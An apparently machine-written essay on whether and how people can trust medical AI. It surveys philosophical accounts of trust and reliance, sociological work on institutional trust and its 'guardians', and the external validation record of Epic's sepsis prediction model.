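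The claim about trust is easier to dispute. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects to Hatherley that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. Ryan gives the usual answer to risk-assessment views, that they describe only reliance. But people who say they trust a map application to find the fastest route may reasonably ask why philosophers should decide what counts as trust. Al answers in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that trust can motivate the people we trust, a function it lacks in our dealings with AI. A night doctor may take more care if he knows that a patient is counting on him, but the patient's trust does not affect the model's next score.

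Bryson also argues that trust holds only between peers, and that software is not our peer. This seems too strong, since small children trust their parents. A better argument in the same piece is that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that we know how likely it is to do its task and whom to hold accountable if it causes damage. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, replies that accountability can support trust instead of replacing it. People may feel calmer getting into a driverless car because they know the manufacturer must answer for a crash.

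### Whether talk of trusting AI does harm

*Intentional machines* (Starke et al., 2022) separates the claim that we cannot trust AI from the claim that we should not. Either could be true without the other. A driver who says she trusts her brakes may be speaking loosely but doing no harm, and encouraging people to trust models could be harmful even if such trust were possible.

Hatherley's moral worry is that if models become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend for important decisions on something that cannot care about them. Nickel answers that doctors would still manage patients' care and carry out research, and that patients would have to trust them in both roles.

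Ryan is more concerned about blame, arguing that calling AI trustworthy gives software a standing it does not deserve and lets its makers disown responsibility. Bryson warns that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", which corrupt firms could use to avoid their obligations. After a patient's death, for example, a hospital spokesman might say that the AI had let everyone down, and listeners might not think to ask who had bought it.

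Some developers encourage attitudes that suit people better than software. Nickel cites Siau and Wang's 2018 advice to developers that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet would help users form initial trust. The evidence that such trust shifts blame is weaker. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. Viehoff also cites experiments in which young adults attributed more agency and responsibility to autonomous-seeming technology than older people did, so the worry has some basis. Nickel suspects that responsibility usually gets lost simply because many people design, install and maintain a system. If so, replacing "trust" with "reliance" would help little, because the spokesman could just as easily say that the hospital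 had relied on the AI.

### Two ways to miss a patient

Suppose the hospital's model fails to flag the patient and she comes to harm. This could happen in two ways. In the *unlucky miss*, the developer reported honestly that the model catches 80% of patients who deteriorate, and she is among the other 20%. In the *hidden fault*, the developer discovered that the model often misses patients who, like her, take heart medicine that keeps their pulse from rising, and left this out of the report to secure the sale. The harm is the same, but most people would say only the hidden fault involves a betrayal. An account of trust in AI should explain why this is so and who betrayed whom.

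Ryan's view does this without requiring trust in the model, because Ryan accepts that people can trust developers and their organisations. After the unlucky miss, the hospital has reason to be disappointed. With the hidden fault, the developer betrayed the hospital, which had trusted the developer to report what it knew.

Sutrop (2019), in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly distinguishes trust from reliance, and criticises the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI for ignoring the difference. Nickel, like Durán and Pozzi, attributes to Sutrop a *reductive* view, on which trust in AI is really trust in the people who design, deploy and oversee it. A defender of this view would judge both failures as Ryan does. But while Ryan wants people to stop talking about trustworthy AI, a defender of the reductive view can let them continue and interpret what they say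 as claims about the people behind it. The defender can still say that betrayal is possible, and has to give up only the literal idea that people trust the model itself.

Ryan uses much the same translation against Buechner and Tavani, who argue that we can trust a network of people and software as a whole. They borrow an example from the philosopher Margaret Walker, in which a passenger resents an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that if the passenger trusts the airline and not its individual staff, the example gives no reason to say she trusts its software.

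Nickel raises two difficulties for the reductive view. The first is that doctors and developers usually do not know each other, though this matters little. Somebody quarantined at home may come to trust whoever delivers the parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several, and a patient could similarly trust whoever is responsible for the computer that monitors her. The second is that judging a model is different from judging its makers, since good developers can produce a bad model and bad developers a good one. No developer has said that this particular patient is deteriorating, so a doctor who acts on an alert is not taking a developer's word for it.

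### Discretionary authority

Nickel's own account gives the model a larger part. In his view, to trust something is to give it discretion over a matter of value because of what we expect it to do and what we think it ought to do. *Discretion* means the authority to answer a question that no rule settles in advance. The ward has no rule for which of thirty patients the doctor should visit first. If the doctor used to decide by his own judgment and now goes mainly by the model's scores, he has given the model some of his discretion.

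A model "ought" to perform its function in the sense that a kettle ought to boil water, which does not require good will. But when developers invite a doctor to rely on the model for that function, they also owe the doctor a moral obligation to make sure that it does what they have led him to expect. The model is then, as Nickel puts it, "the object, but not the bearer" of the obligation.

The developers broke this obligation by hiding the fault, but not through the unlucky miss, since they had told him that the model would miss one patient in five. He can rightly blame them for hiding the fault. The patient can too, even though she never gave the model any authority herself, because Nickel holds that developers also take on a duty of care towards patients.

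The account also covers breaches that occur even when the model misses no patients. Suppose the hospital's managers secretly use the alert records to compare how quickly doctors respond. If the doctor did not know about this use and would not endorse it, Nickel would call the doctor's trust in the model unsound. This would hold even if every alert were right, so measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

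Viehoff objects that if the doctor feels betrayed by the developers, it was the developers he trusted. Nickel can allow for this because he doesn't insist that trust in a model is more than trust in its makers. He compares the doctor to a concert-goer who forms an opinion of a composer through the music, without meeting the composer or even knowing the name. Similarly, the doctor trusts the developers through the model. If this is right, Nickel's account is a more detailed version of the reductive view. It gives up the idea that whatever we trust most directly must be able to betray us, but it explains how a doctor's expectations of a model are connected to what people owe him.

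### Trust that needs no agent

Other accounts do not require the trusted thing to be an agent. C. Thi Nguyen, whose view Viehoff summarises, holds that to trust something is to rely on it with an *unquestioning attitude*, accepting at once that it will do its part and tending to brush aside doubts. Nguyen applies this to people, ropes and the ground underfoot. A climber who keeps wondering about her rope merely relies on it, but she trusts it once she stops thinking about it and attends to the next hold. Nobody could climb, or do much else, while questioning everything they depended on, and Nguyen thinks trust is how we make other people and things part of our own agency.

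On this view, the patient who sleeps soundly because a computer is monitoring her is trusting the model. If the doctor questions every alert after his run of false alarms, he does not trust the model.

A rope does not seem able to betray anyone, but Viehoff suggests on Nguyen's behalf that "betrayal" is often too strong a word even between people. A lecturer is only slightly annoyed when a student misses an online appointment, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Perhaps all failures of trust involve a sudden reversal of what the person had taken for granted.

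Nguyen's account does not distinguish the two failures, because the patient took the model for granted in both and the reversal is equally sudden. Nguyen can still say that the developer who hid the fault wronged the patient, but has to explain this by duties of honesty rather than by her unquestioning attitude. That attitude also leaves open whether her trust was justified. The climber can reasonably stop thinking about her rope if the manufacturer tested it and she inspected it before setting off, but not if she found it in a shed.

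Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, likewise leave out motives but say more about justification. Their basic notion, *simple trust*, is the willingness to rely on something without monitoring it. A thing is trustworthy if its properties are good reasons to rely on it in this way. *Reflective trust* is the belief that the thing is trustworthy, and *paradigmatic trust* combines this belief with the willingness. People can have the belief or the willingness alone. The patient may have simple trust in the model without any belief about its properties, and the doctor may believe that the model needs no checking yet be unable to stop checking it. In an example from the paper, a data scientist has good grounds to trust the predictions of a model she helped build, but has only simple trust that it will serve her client's business goals, which she cannot judge.

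A later version of this account treats trust as a matter of degree. The less time and effort people spend checking a model they rely on, the more they trust it. If the doctor used to reread the patient's chart for ten minutes after each alert and now takes two, his trust has grown. Time spent checking is easier to measure than good will, but it does not show whether the trust is reasonable, since a ward too short of staff to check anything would count as trusting the model most. The account therefore also requires that reliance be appropriate and motivated by objective reasons.

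Ferrario and colleagues' definitions separate the two failures. In the unlucky miss, the model may have been trustworthy and failed anyway, whereas the model with the hidden fault was not trustworthy for patients on that medicine. If nobody, including the developer, had noticed the fault, the model would have been just as untrustworthy and the doctor just as mistaken, but nobody would have deceived him. Simple trust cannot capture this difference, because the difference lies in what the developer knew, not in what the model was like. Nickel objects that a doctor who merely stops monitoring has only herself to blame if this proves unwise. Ferrario and colleagues allow that developers may have moral obligations to people who trust their models, but they don't include these obligations in their definition of trust. Of these accounts, theirs is the closest to a performance-based one, since it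 covers what hospitals can measure but not betrayal.

*Keep Trusting* offers a compromise by treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. Viehoff doubts that rival accounts can coexist so easily, because they disagree about the same cases. Baier thinks Kant's neighbours merely relied on his walks, while Nguyen thinks they trusted him once they stopped thinking about it. The compromise does little harm in practice if speakers say which notion they mean. Otherwise, a hospital might show that its doctors have stopped checking the model and then describe this to patients as trust, which would wrongly suggest that somebody had made the patients a commitment.

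### Distrust

Viehoff would extend the concept of trust to models because people could then distrust them too. If models can't be trusted or distrusted, a nurse who doubts one can at most decline to rely on it, and often she doesn't have that choice. Distrust would let her keep using the model while watching it closely, and if enough users expressed their distrust, designers might respond. Viehoff thinks this benefit probably outweighs the risk of making people gullible, but admits that the question is partly empirical and the effects are hard to predict.

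A sceptic can reply that the nurse can distrust the developer, and the two failures support this reply. After the unlucky miss, distrust would be a mistake, since one missed patient is no evidence against a report that the model misses one in five. After the hidden fault, distrusting only the model would not be enough, because a developer that hid one fault may have hidden others, perhaps in other products the hospital uses. Viehoff comes close to this position and sees some reason to prefer moderate accounts such as Nickel's, which allow trust in models but keep the expectation that somebody will meet an obligation.

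### What developers cannot foresee

One objection to tracing betrayal back to developers, which Ryan takes from Andreas Matthias, is that a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers neither predicted nor controlled. It would therefore be unjust to hold them responsible for what it does. Suppose the hospital's model retrains itself every month on the ward's records and gradually begins to miss patients on the heart medicine. Nobody put this fault into the model or knew about it.

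Ryan replies that companies already answer for the products they sell. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to blame the car's autonomy. Bryson observes that banks and governments employ people who learn, act independently and have brains far harder to inspect than any software. We still hold these institutions accountable by keeping records of who did what and why.

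These replies work because a developer can foresee that errors will happen without foreseeing any particular one. Even if it cannot predict which patient the model will miss, it can know that a model that retrains itself may get worse, so it can test each version, tell the hospital about the retraining and halt it if results decline. Bryson proposes making firms liable unless they can prove this diligence, with logs of who changed the code and why, documented tests before release and monitoring afterwards. An outsider can check whether a firm has done all this even if the model is opaque. Evidence of the hidden fault, for instance, would be in the developer's test results and correspondence, where an outsider could find it without understanding how the model computes its score.

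Ryan reports the complaint that such responsibility would slow progress by making companies more cautious, and answers that they should be cautious if it makes their products safer.

Matthias is still right about some cases. If the developer tested, disclosed and monitored as it should, and the retrained model missed the patient for a reason nobody could have discovered in time, nobody betrayed her. A court might still order the developer to compensate her, but that wouldn't mean the developer deserved blame. Medicine has long had such cases, as when a properly tested drug turns out to have a rare side effect. They are closer to the unlucky miss than to the hidden fault, and developers are still responsible for what they knew or could have found out.

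Defenders of relational accounts can therefore accept that the hospital's model is not an agent. They need a responsible party who invited others to rely on the model, who can find out how it is performing and correct or withdraw it, and who must answer for concealing what they know. A model can lack such a party, for example because its developer has gone out of business or because the hospital's staff adapted a freely available model without anyone taking charge of it. The model might still perform well, and the doctor could still have good evidence for relying on it, but the patient would have nobody behind it to trust.

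## Trust in the institutions that surround a model

Like most patients, the patient on the ward could not name the model's developer and has never met its purchaser. If she trusts somebody to have checked the model, she trusts strangers, through arrangements she knows only in outline. Sociologists studied this kind of trust long before people worried about AI models, and the argument from institutions draws on their work.

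In this debate, "institution" can mean an organisation, such as the hospital, the developer or a regulator, or it can mean the rules that bind those organisations and the licences, inspections and penalties that enforce them. A person can trust one without trusting the other. For example, a patient may think little of the hospital's managers but still expect the law to stop them from buying a useless model.

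### Confidence in systems

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguishes confidence from trust. People are *confident* when they expect things to go well without considering an alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. If things go badly, they blame something outside themselves. People *trust* when they choose one course over another, knowing that somebody may let them down and that they would then regret the choice. A parent who hires a babysitter could have stayed at home, so if the evening goes badly she will partly blame herself.

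In Luhmann's terms, the hospital's purchaser trusted the developer, because he could have bought another model or none. The patient, who cannot ask for a ward without the model, is at most confident. But Luhmann thought the difference lay in how people see their situation, so a person who sees a visit to the doctor as unavoidable has confidence in medicine, while one who sees it as a risky choice has to trust. If the hospital gave patients a form for declining computer monitoring, some who had only been confident would come to trust, and others would decline the monitoring.

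*System trust* was Luhmann's earlier name for confidence. *Trust and Confidence* (Morgner, 2013) distinguishes it from trust in a person, which people build step by step and which one betrayal may end. System trust comes from the experience that something keeps working, as money does each time a shop accepts it. People acquire it quickly and keep it despite individual disappointments.

Hospitals benefit from this durability, since they could hardly function if every missed diagnosis destroyed patients' confidence in medicine. But it also makes system trust slow to respond to failure. Morgner asks what signs would show that an economy or a political system had stopped working well, and why people should trust those signs. A patient who hears of one missed case will probably go on expecting the model to work. She would be wrong to do so if the miss came from a hidden fault rather than bad luck,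 but she cannot tell which it was.

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) draws on the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's account of how people come to trust such systems. Giddens called them *abstract systems* and described trust in them as a "faceless commitment". People meet an abstract system only at its *access points*, where a representative deals with them in person. The nurse who told the patient about the computer was an access point. If she seemed competent and unworried, some of the patient's trust in her may have carried over to the arrangements behind her, although she may know no more about the model than the patient does.

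Lynne Zucker, an American sociologist, gave a historical account of why people came to need trust of this kind. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) summarises her account, in which trust based on personal dealings declined in the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as immigration, internal migration, long-distance trade and the rapid turnover of firms led people to deal increasingly with strangers. *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, 2017), which Zucker co-wrote, distinguishes three forms of trust production. *Process-based* trust comes from past dealings, *characteristics-based* trust from who the other party is, such as a shared background, and *institution-based* trust from formal arrangements such as licences and contracts. The paper proposes that different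 degrees of uncertainty call for different forms.

The patient has process-based trust in the hospital because it treated her well two years ago. But she has had no dealings with the model, and it has no background she could share. Of Zucker's grounds for trust, only the formal arrangements could apply to the model.

### Who guards the guardians

Susan Shapiro studied what happens when people hand their affairs to strangers whom they cannot choose, instruct, watch or punish. She called the resulting trust *impersonal*. People can avoid it by doing without the service, spreading the risk, dealing only with people they know, or writing a contract. None of these helps the patient much. She could not write a contract for the model because she does not know what a good contract would require. Shapiro observes that people often turn to experts because they lack this kind of knowledge.

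Societies therefore create what Shapiro calls *guardians* of trust. Professional codes require honesty and disclosure. Examinations and licences control who may practise, inspectors and auditors check those who do, and insurance compensates people when the other measures fail. Mark Granovetter, another sociologist, would say these controls replace trust rather than produce it. Shapiro replies that only measures that remove nearly all uncertainty would make trust unnecessary. Dealing with friends also reduces uncertainty, yet nobody concludes that friends do not trust each other.

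Guardians are strangers too, and the people they protect can't check them either. Shapiro gives the example of accounting firms, which may earn half or more of their revenue from one client and can ruin themselves by reporting honestly on it. Some swindlers seek out inspections because passing one attracts customers. Others have told investors that an insurance company guaranteed their money, when the company had no assets and the swindlers ran it themselves. Every failure creates demand for another layer of guardians, who also need checking.

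Extra rules have drawbacks even when everyone obeys them, because rules that prevent experts from abusing their judgment also prevent them from using it well. Shapiro calls this the *paradox of proceduralism*. If the hospital required a doctor to visit within five minutes of every alert, no doctor could ignore the model out of laziness. But on the general ward, where three alerts in four are false, the rule would often take doctors away from patients who needed them more.

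Lie-Panis (2026) argues in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* that reputation can stop the regress of guardians, because the community as a whole watches those who enforce its rules. This is plausible in a village where neighbours notice who harvests out of season, but less so for auditors of AI models, since patients cannot see whether an auditor was careless. An auditor's reputation would suffer only if journalists, courts or whistle-blowers brought the carelessness to light.

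Others think the regress has no complete solution. Mollering (2005), in *Understanding trust from the perspective*, argues that trust can rest on institutions, meaning established rules and roles, but that people must then trust the institutions too, and that some leap of faith always remains. The philosopher Onora O'Neill took a similar view in her 2002 Reith Lectures, saying that people need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete" (quoted by the University of Cambridge).

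The regress is less serious than it seems, because the chain need not end with a guardian whom nobody has to watch. Different guardians only need to be likely to notice each other's failures, which depends more on their independence than on their number. Suppose three bodies each examine a model and each misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three rely on the developer's own test results, and the fault does not appear there, they will all miss it. Shapiro likewise notes that overlapping guardians sometimes form a safety net and sometimes fail together.

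### Knowles and Richards's model

Bran Knowles and John Richards applied this sociology to trust in AI among the public, meaning people without technical training who are subject to AI models more often than they choose to use them. Most earlier research on trust in AI had studied users. In one influential account, a person first forms a belief about a system, then decides to accept a risk, and then acts.

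Knowles and Richards argue that the public cannot properly complete any of these steps. People lack the expertise to form a sound belief about a model, and they encounter more and more models, often without knowing it. They can't easily decide to accept risks they don't understand, and deciding whether AI is good for society is different from deciding whether to depend on a colleague. Acting on trust would mean adopting the model, but nobody adopts the model that scores their loan application, so public distrust does not discipline firms in the way a boycott might.

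Knowles and Richards conclude that the object of public trust or distrust is "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the wider system that sets rules for the organisations that develop and use AI and provides the means to enforce them. They explicitly exclude the companies themselves. Someone could distrust every technology firm and still trust AI in this sense if they expected the rules to restrain those firms. By the same reasoning, when people see untrustworthy models in use, both the rules and the developers have failed.

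Following Giddens, they describe such a system along three dimensions. *Signification* concerns signs that people know how to read, such as a doctor's white coat. *Legitimation* concerns norms, which people take seriously when they see that breaking them is punished. *Domination* concerns power, meaning who controls the resources and who can tell others what to do.

On the ward, an approval mark on the monitor would belong to signification. A rule against selling a model with an undisclosed fault would belong to legitimation, and an inspector's power to demand the developer's test results and withdraw the model would belong to domination. Any of these can fail, for example if each firm designs its own mark, offenders go unpunished, or the inspector lacks the skill to read the results. They also depend on each other, since a patient learns little from a mark that no inspector could have refused.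 In 2021, Knowles and Richards saw many ethical principles for AI but very little enforcement, and thought the public had good reason to be distrustful.

According to Knowles and Richards, if rules and enforcement did exist, the public would learn of them through *facework*. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for what people do to live up to the image they claim, and Giddens and later Frens Kroeger extended it to the representatives of abstract systems. For AI, these representatives include developers, legislators and regulators. They do good facework when they announce that they have withdrawn a harmful model or explain how rigorous a certificate is, and bad facework when they exaggerate what AI will soon do, hide failures, or let every firm certify itself.

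Knowles and Richards also count explaining a model's inner workings to the public as bad facework. They argue that such explanations suggest people have to understand models to be safe from them, when regulators should be doing that work. This objection has some force against a developer who publishes a diagram of a model and calls it accountability, but it is weaker when someone needs to contest a decision. A person refused a loan needs to know why, even if an auditor has approved the model.

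For Knowles and Richards, facework must be backed by documentation that outsiders can audit. Developers would record what data they used, how they tested the model and what they intended it for. Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could use these documents, which others have compared to nutrition labels, so the readers would be independent auditors with the power to act on what they found. The auditors would need agreed statistical evidence for ideas such as fairness, and a record of past decisions about particular models, similar to case law, to help them judge similar cases consistently. Knowles and Richards also want somebody to examine the wider system in which a model is used. Staff on a hospital ward may correct for a biased model, or do harm by using a faultless one badly.

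In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) sorted research on trust in AI by whether it concerned trust in the technology, the organisation behind it, or the wider structure of laws and sanctions. They found that most of the research concerned the technology. A researcher who asks patients whether they trust "the AI" may get answers about any of the three.

### The argument and its premises

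The argument from institutions, where an institution means rules and their enforcement, has three premises:

1. Members of the public cannot assess individual AI models.
2. People who cannot assess individual things of some kind can reasonably trust a working system of rules that covers them.
3. A working system of rules can make individual models trustworthy.

So if such a system of rules exists, the public can reasonably trust the models it covers without assessing them. But someone can accept this argument and still think that no existing system is good enough, as Knowles and Richards did.

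The claim that the public cannot assess models is hard to deny. Education might help a little, but *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023), which favours teaching people about AI, says that relying on citizens alone would be unrealistic and even unfair. Still, the claim applies better to individuals than to groups. A consumer association with a thousand rejection letters may be able to tell whether a bank's model is biased, even though a single rejected applicant can't. Shapiro noted that people often pool their resources in this way to watch those they depend on. The public can therefore do some of the monitoring itself, which gives it better evidence about the rules than a passive public would have.

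The premise about reasonable trust depends on the rules working, but the patient sees only signs that they are. Those signs are easy to produce, as the career of Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, showed.

O'Neill's best-known objection is that more trust is the wrong goal, because misplaced trust does harm. She argues that the goal should be trustworthiness, along with evidence that helps people tell who is trustworthy. A programme for promoting trust through signs and facework could succeed completely even if the regulator never refused an approval. The motive for promoting trust is also a concern. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, cite Laux and colleagues' view that official emphasis on trustworthy AI in the European Union is meant to get people to use AI more.

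Knowles and Richards reply that seeking to earn trust forces people to become more trustworthy. This would be convincing if losing the public's trust harmed a developer. But Knowles and Richards had already argued that the public cannot refuse AI models, so distrust has little effect on the market. Any pressure on developers has to come from voters, courts or the press. O'Neill's objection therefore rules out treating trust itself as a sign of success, but it does not refute the premise.

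It also suggests sorting good signs from bad ones by asking whether the patient would have seen the same sign if nobody were enforcing the rules. Any firm can print a logo, but a regulator would find it much harder to falsely announce that it had forced three named models off the market, since the developers would object. Such an announcement is therefore better evidence of enforcement than a logo. It also shows that three bad models had reached the market, so a reader might sensibly trust the rules more and the models less.

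The remaining premise is that rules can make models trustworthy, by giving developers a reason to take care and by keeping bad models out. Both depend on whether auditors can tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose 10% of the models that developers submit have a serious fault, and auditors approve 95% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 models, they approve 855 sound ones and 20 faulty ones, so about 2% of approved models are faulty. If the auditors approve half of the faulty models, perhaps because developers pay them, the figure rises to nearly 6%. If they approve everything, it is 10%, and patients learn nothing from approval. Patients can't distinguish these cases by the approval mark, which looks the same in all of them.

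The share of approved models that are faulty also depends on what developers submit. If half of all submitted models had faults, about 17% of the models approved by the careful auditors would be faulty. This matters in practice because the swindlers Shapiro describes seek inspection, knowing that a pass is good for business.

An auditor who wants to catch faulty models has to test them or examine somebody else's tests. Checking that the developer followed the right procedures is easier, but Shapiro points out that a professional can follow every basic procedure and still make serious mistakes. For example, a developer might document each step of a test that used the wrong label for deterioration. So the argument from institutions still depends on measured performance, because it works only if somebody in the system of rules has good measurements and acts on them. It does explain how a patient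 who has seen no measurements could benefit from them, which performance-based accounts left unexplained.

Luhmann's distinction raises a further doubt about the conclusion, because it may seem pointless to ask whether the patient's trust is reasonable if she has no alternative. But she can still ask for more frequent checks by a nurse, complain afterwards, or support a politician who promises stricter inspections. Whether she has reason to do any of these depends on how well the rules work.

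### Credentials and managed opacity

People already trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Patients, for example, rely on a surgeon's training, her licence and the hospital's decision to employ her. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that this practice could guide how people use opaque models.

In the debate over whether people demand more transparency from AI than from one another, Ross thinks that AI should be compared with experts rather than ordinary people. We expect an ordinary person who makes an important decision about us to give reasons we can understand, but we don't expect this of an epidemiologist or a structural engineer, because following their reasons would take years of training. People act responsibly when they evacuate their homes on a forecaster's advice, even though they can't follow the reasoning behind it. Ross suggests that we demand transparency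 mainly to establish trustworthiness, so if we can do that by other means, opacity may be acceptable even when the stakes are high.

The analogy shows that a patient can reasonably rely on something without understanding it. One important difference is that another surgeon can question a surgeon's reasoning, while even specialists may be unable to do this with an essentially opaque model. Ross's comparison therefore fits the patient's position better than the developer's.

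Credentials are also less informative about models than about people. An examination tests a medical student on a small sample of cases, and examiners infer that she can handle others because they know roughly how human competence generalises. They have much less reason to make that inference about a model, which can do well in tests and badly at another hospital. A developer can also replace a model after it earns a credential, whereas a surgeon remains the same person after she qualifies. A credential for a model would have to name the version, the kind of ward and the task, and lapse when any of these changed.

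Trust in a machine sometimes comes from the organisation that uses it rather than from the law. *Trusting the (ro)botic other*, a 2016 paper, describes "zones of trust" in which people who trust an organisation also trust the robots they meet there, because they assume that somebody has tested them in the "back corridors". A patient who trusts a hospital's robots for this reason cannot see whether anyone has tested them.

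Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose a way for organisations and regulators to manage opacity when they cannot remove it. They separate *accidental* opacity, which comes from poor documentation, bad design or secrecy, from *per se* opacity, which comes from the complexity of the model and resembles Humphreys's essential opacity. Their proposal has three stages:

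1. Developers reduce accidental opacity, for instance by writing clearer documents and testing whether users understand them.
2. Developers and expert users set limits on a model they cannot fully explain. They use tools that approximate its reasoning, and state the conditions under which it is safe to use.
3. Where understanding runs out, people place their trust in outside audits, human oversight and procedures for challenging a decision.

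Complaints, audits or failures can send a model back to an earlier stage. At each stage, the explanation depends on the recipient's role. A developer gets technical details for finding faults, while a patient gets a plain account of what the result means and how to challenge it. In one illustration, a deep-learning model helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Because nobody can interpret the model's internal logic, the hospital does not let it work alone and documents each diagnosis. Patients can also consult a human expert.

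Herrera and Calderón are more persuasive than Knowles and Richards about what to tell the public. In another of their examples, a welfare agency's algorithm rejects applicants without giving reasons. After an audit, the agency explains each refusal, cites the relevant rule and offers an appeal. Applicants can then correct a mistake about their income without knowing how the algorithm works, and their appeals may also reveal faults that the auditors missed.

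Herrera and Calderón's third stage is less secure. They compare trust in AI to trust in vaccines, which people accept without understanding the biochemistry. But public health authorities recommend a vaccine because trials show that it works, not merely because their procedures are respectable. If an oversight board has no independent tests of a model and understands it no better than its developer does, the patient has no better reason to trust the board than to trust the model.

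### Whether institutional cues change trust

If people trust models because of the rules around them, telling people about those rules should affect their trust, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, Kleizen and colleagues (2023) ran two online survey experiments that told members of the public about measures such as legal compliance, human oversight and protection against discrimination in government uses of AI. The information had little or no effect on trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing attitudes, including trust in government and worries about privacy, were much better predictors.

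This fits the sociologists' view that people acquire system trust over a long time and do not revise it after reading a paragraph. The result does not show that trust in government causes trust in government AI, because the researchers could not randomly assign people's level of trust in government. A generally trusting person might trust both. The result also does not show whether people ignored the measures or doubted that anyone would enforce them, and these problems call for different remedies.

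Certification labels have had more effect. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well a model performs. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that labels work better than descriptions. If they do, it may be because a label indicates that somebody has checked the system, while a list of measures may be only a government's account of what it is doing.

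A model can also affect trust in the institution behind it. Knowles and colleagues cite research in which people who lost trust in an algorithm then lost trust in the organisation behind it. A hospital that endorses a poor model may therefore damage patients' trust in its doctors.

Research on business suggests that strict rules need not drive out trust, although Granovetter's view of controls as a substitute for trust might imply that they would. In *Trust within and between organizations*, Deakin and Wilkinson compared how firms deal with their suppliers under different national systems of regulation. They found no evidence that heavy regulation and formal contracts necessarily reduced trust or cooperation, and some signs that conflict and distrust were more likely where there were few shared norms. But firms that trade repeatedly can see whether the rules protect them, while patients mostly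 cannot.

These findings don't directly address whether trust is warranted. An experiment could test that by giving some participants a label from a certifier who rejects faulty models and others a label from one who approves everything. Participants would also see whatever evidence about their certifier the public would ordinarily have. If both labels raised trust equally, people would be responding to the label rather than the enforcement behind it.

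## Whether those institutions have deserved trust

A patient who relies on a certifier needs that certifier to be good at its job, and the record of real organisations and real rules is mixed. They deserve trust to the extent that they meet four conditions:

1. Someone independent of the developer and the operator checks the system.
2. The checker can see what matters, including known faults.
3. Developers and operators who fail, or who hide a failure, face sanctions.
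4. People whom the system harms can obtain redress.

An independent checker with enough access is likely to find a serious fault. But without sanctions, a developer can read the checker's report and keep selling the model. Redress matters most to the people who were injured, but their claims can also expose faults that the checker missed. These conditions don't guarantee a good result, because an independent and well-informed checker may still be incompetent. A model may also perform well when none of the conditions holds, but its users are then relying on luck.

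### The Epic sepsis model

The imaginary hospital's model closely resembles a real one in the United States. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software, released a model that uses those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with sepsis do better if treatment starts early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In its fact sheet, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published their own test of the model and found an AUC of 0.63. Becker's Hospital Review reported the gap in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs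 worse than claimed, research finds*.

The Michigan test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. An alert is most useful when doctors have been slow to act, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

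Much of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and of little use to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score sometimes only reflected a suspicion they had just acted on. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a doctor had intervened.

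In November 2022 Epic released a second version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own data. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. Hospitals had again adopted the model before any outside team had published a test across several health systems. The first such test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

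This time the outside results supported Epic's own figures, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. But most alerts were still false. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Reaching that sensitivity required a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could badly misjudge what an alert meant.

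Even the improved AUC depends on whether it is calculated by patient or by individual prediction. The usual method uses the highest score a patient ever receives, but a doctor on the ward sees one score at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, found that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 by patient but only 0.62 by individual prediction. Wong and colleagues also found lower figures by individual prediction, though their drop was smaller.

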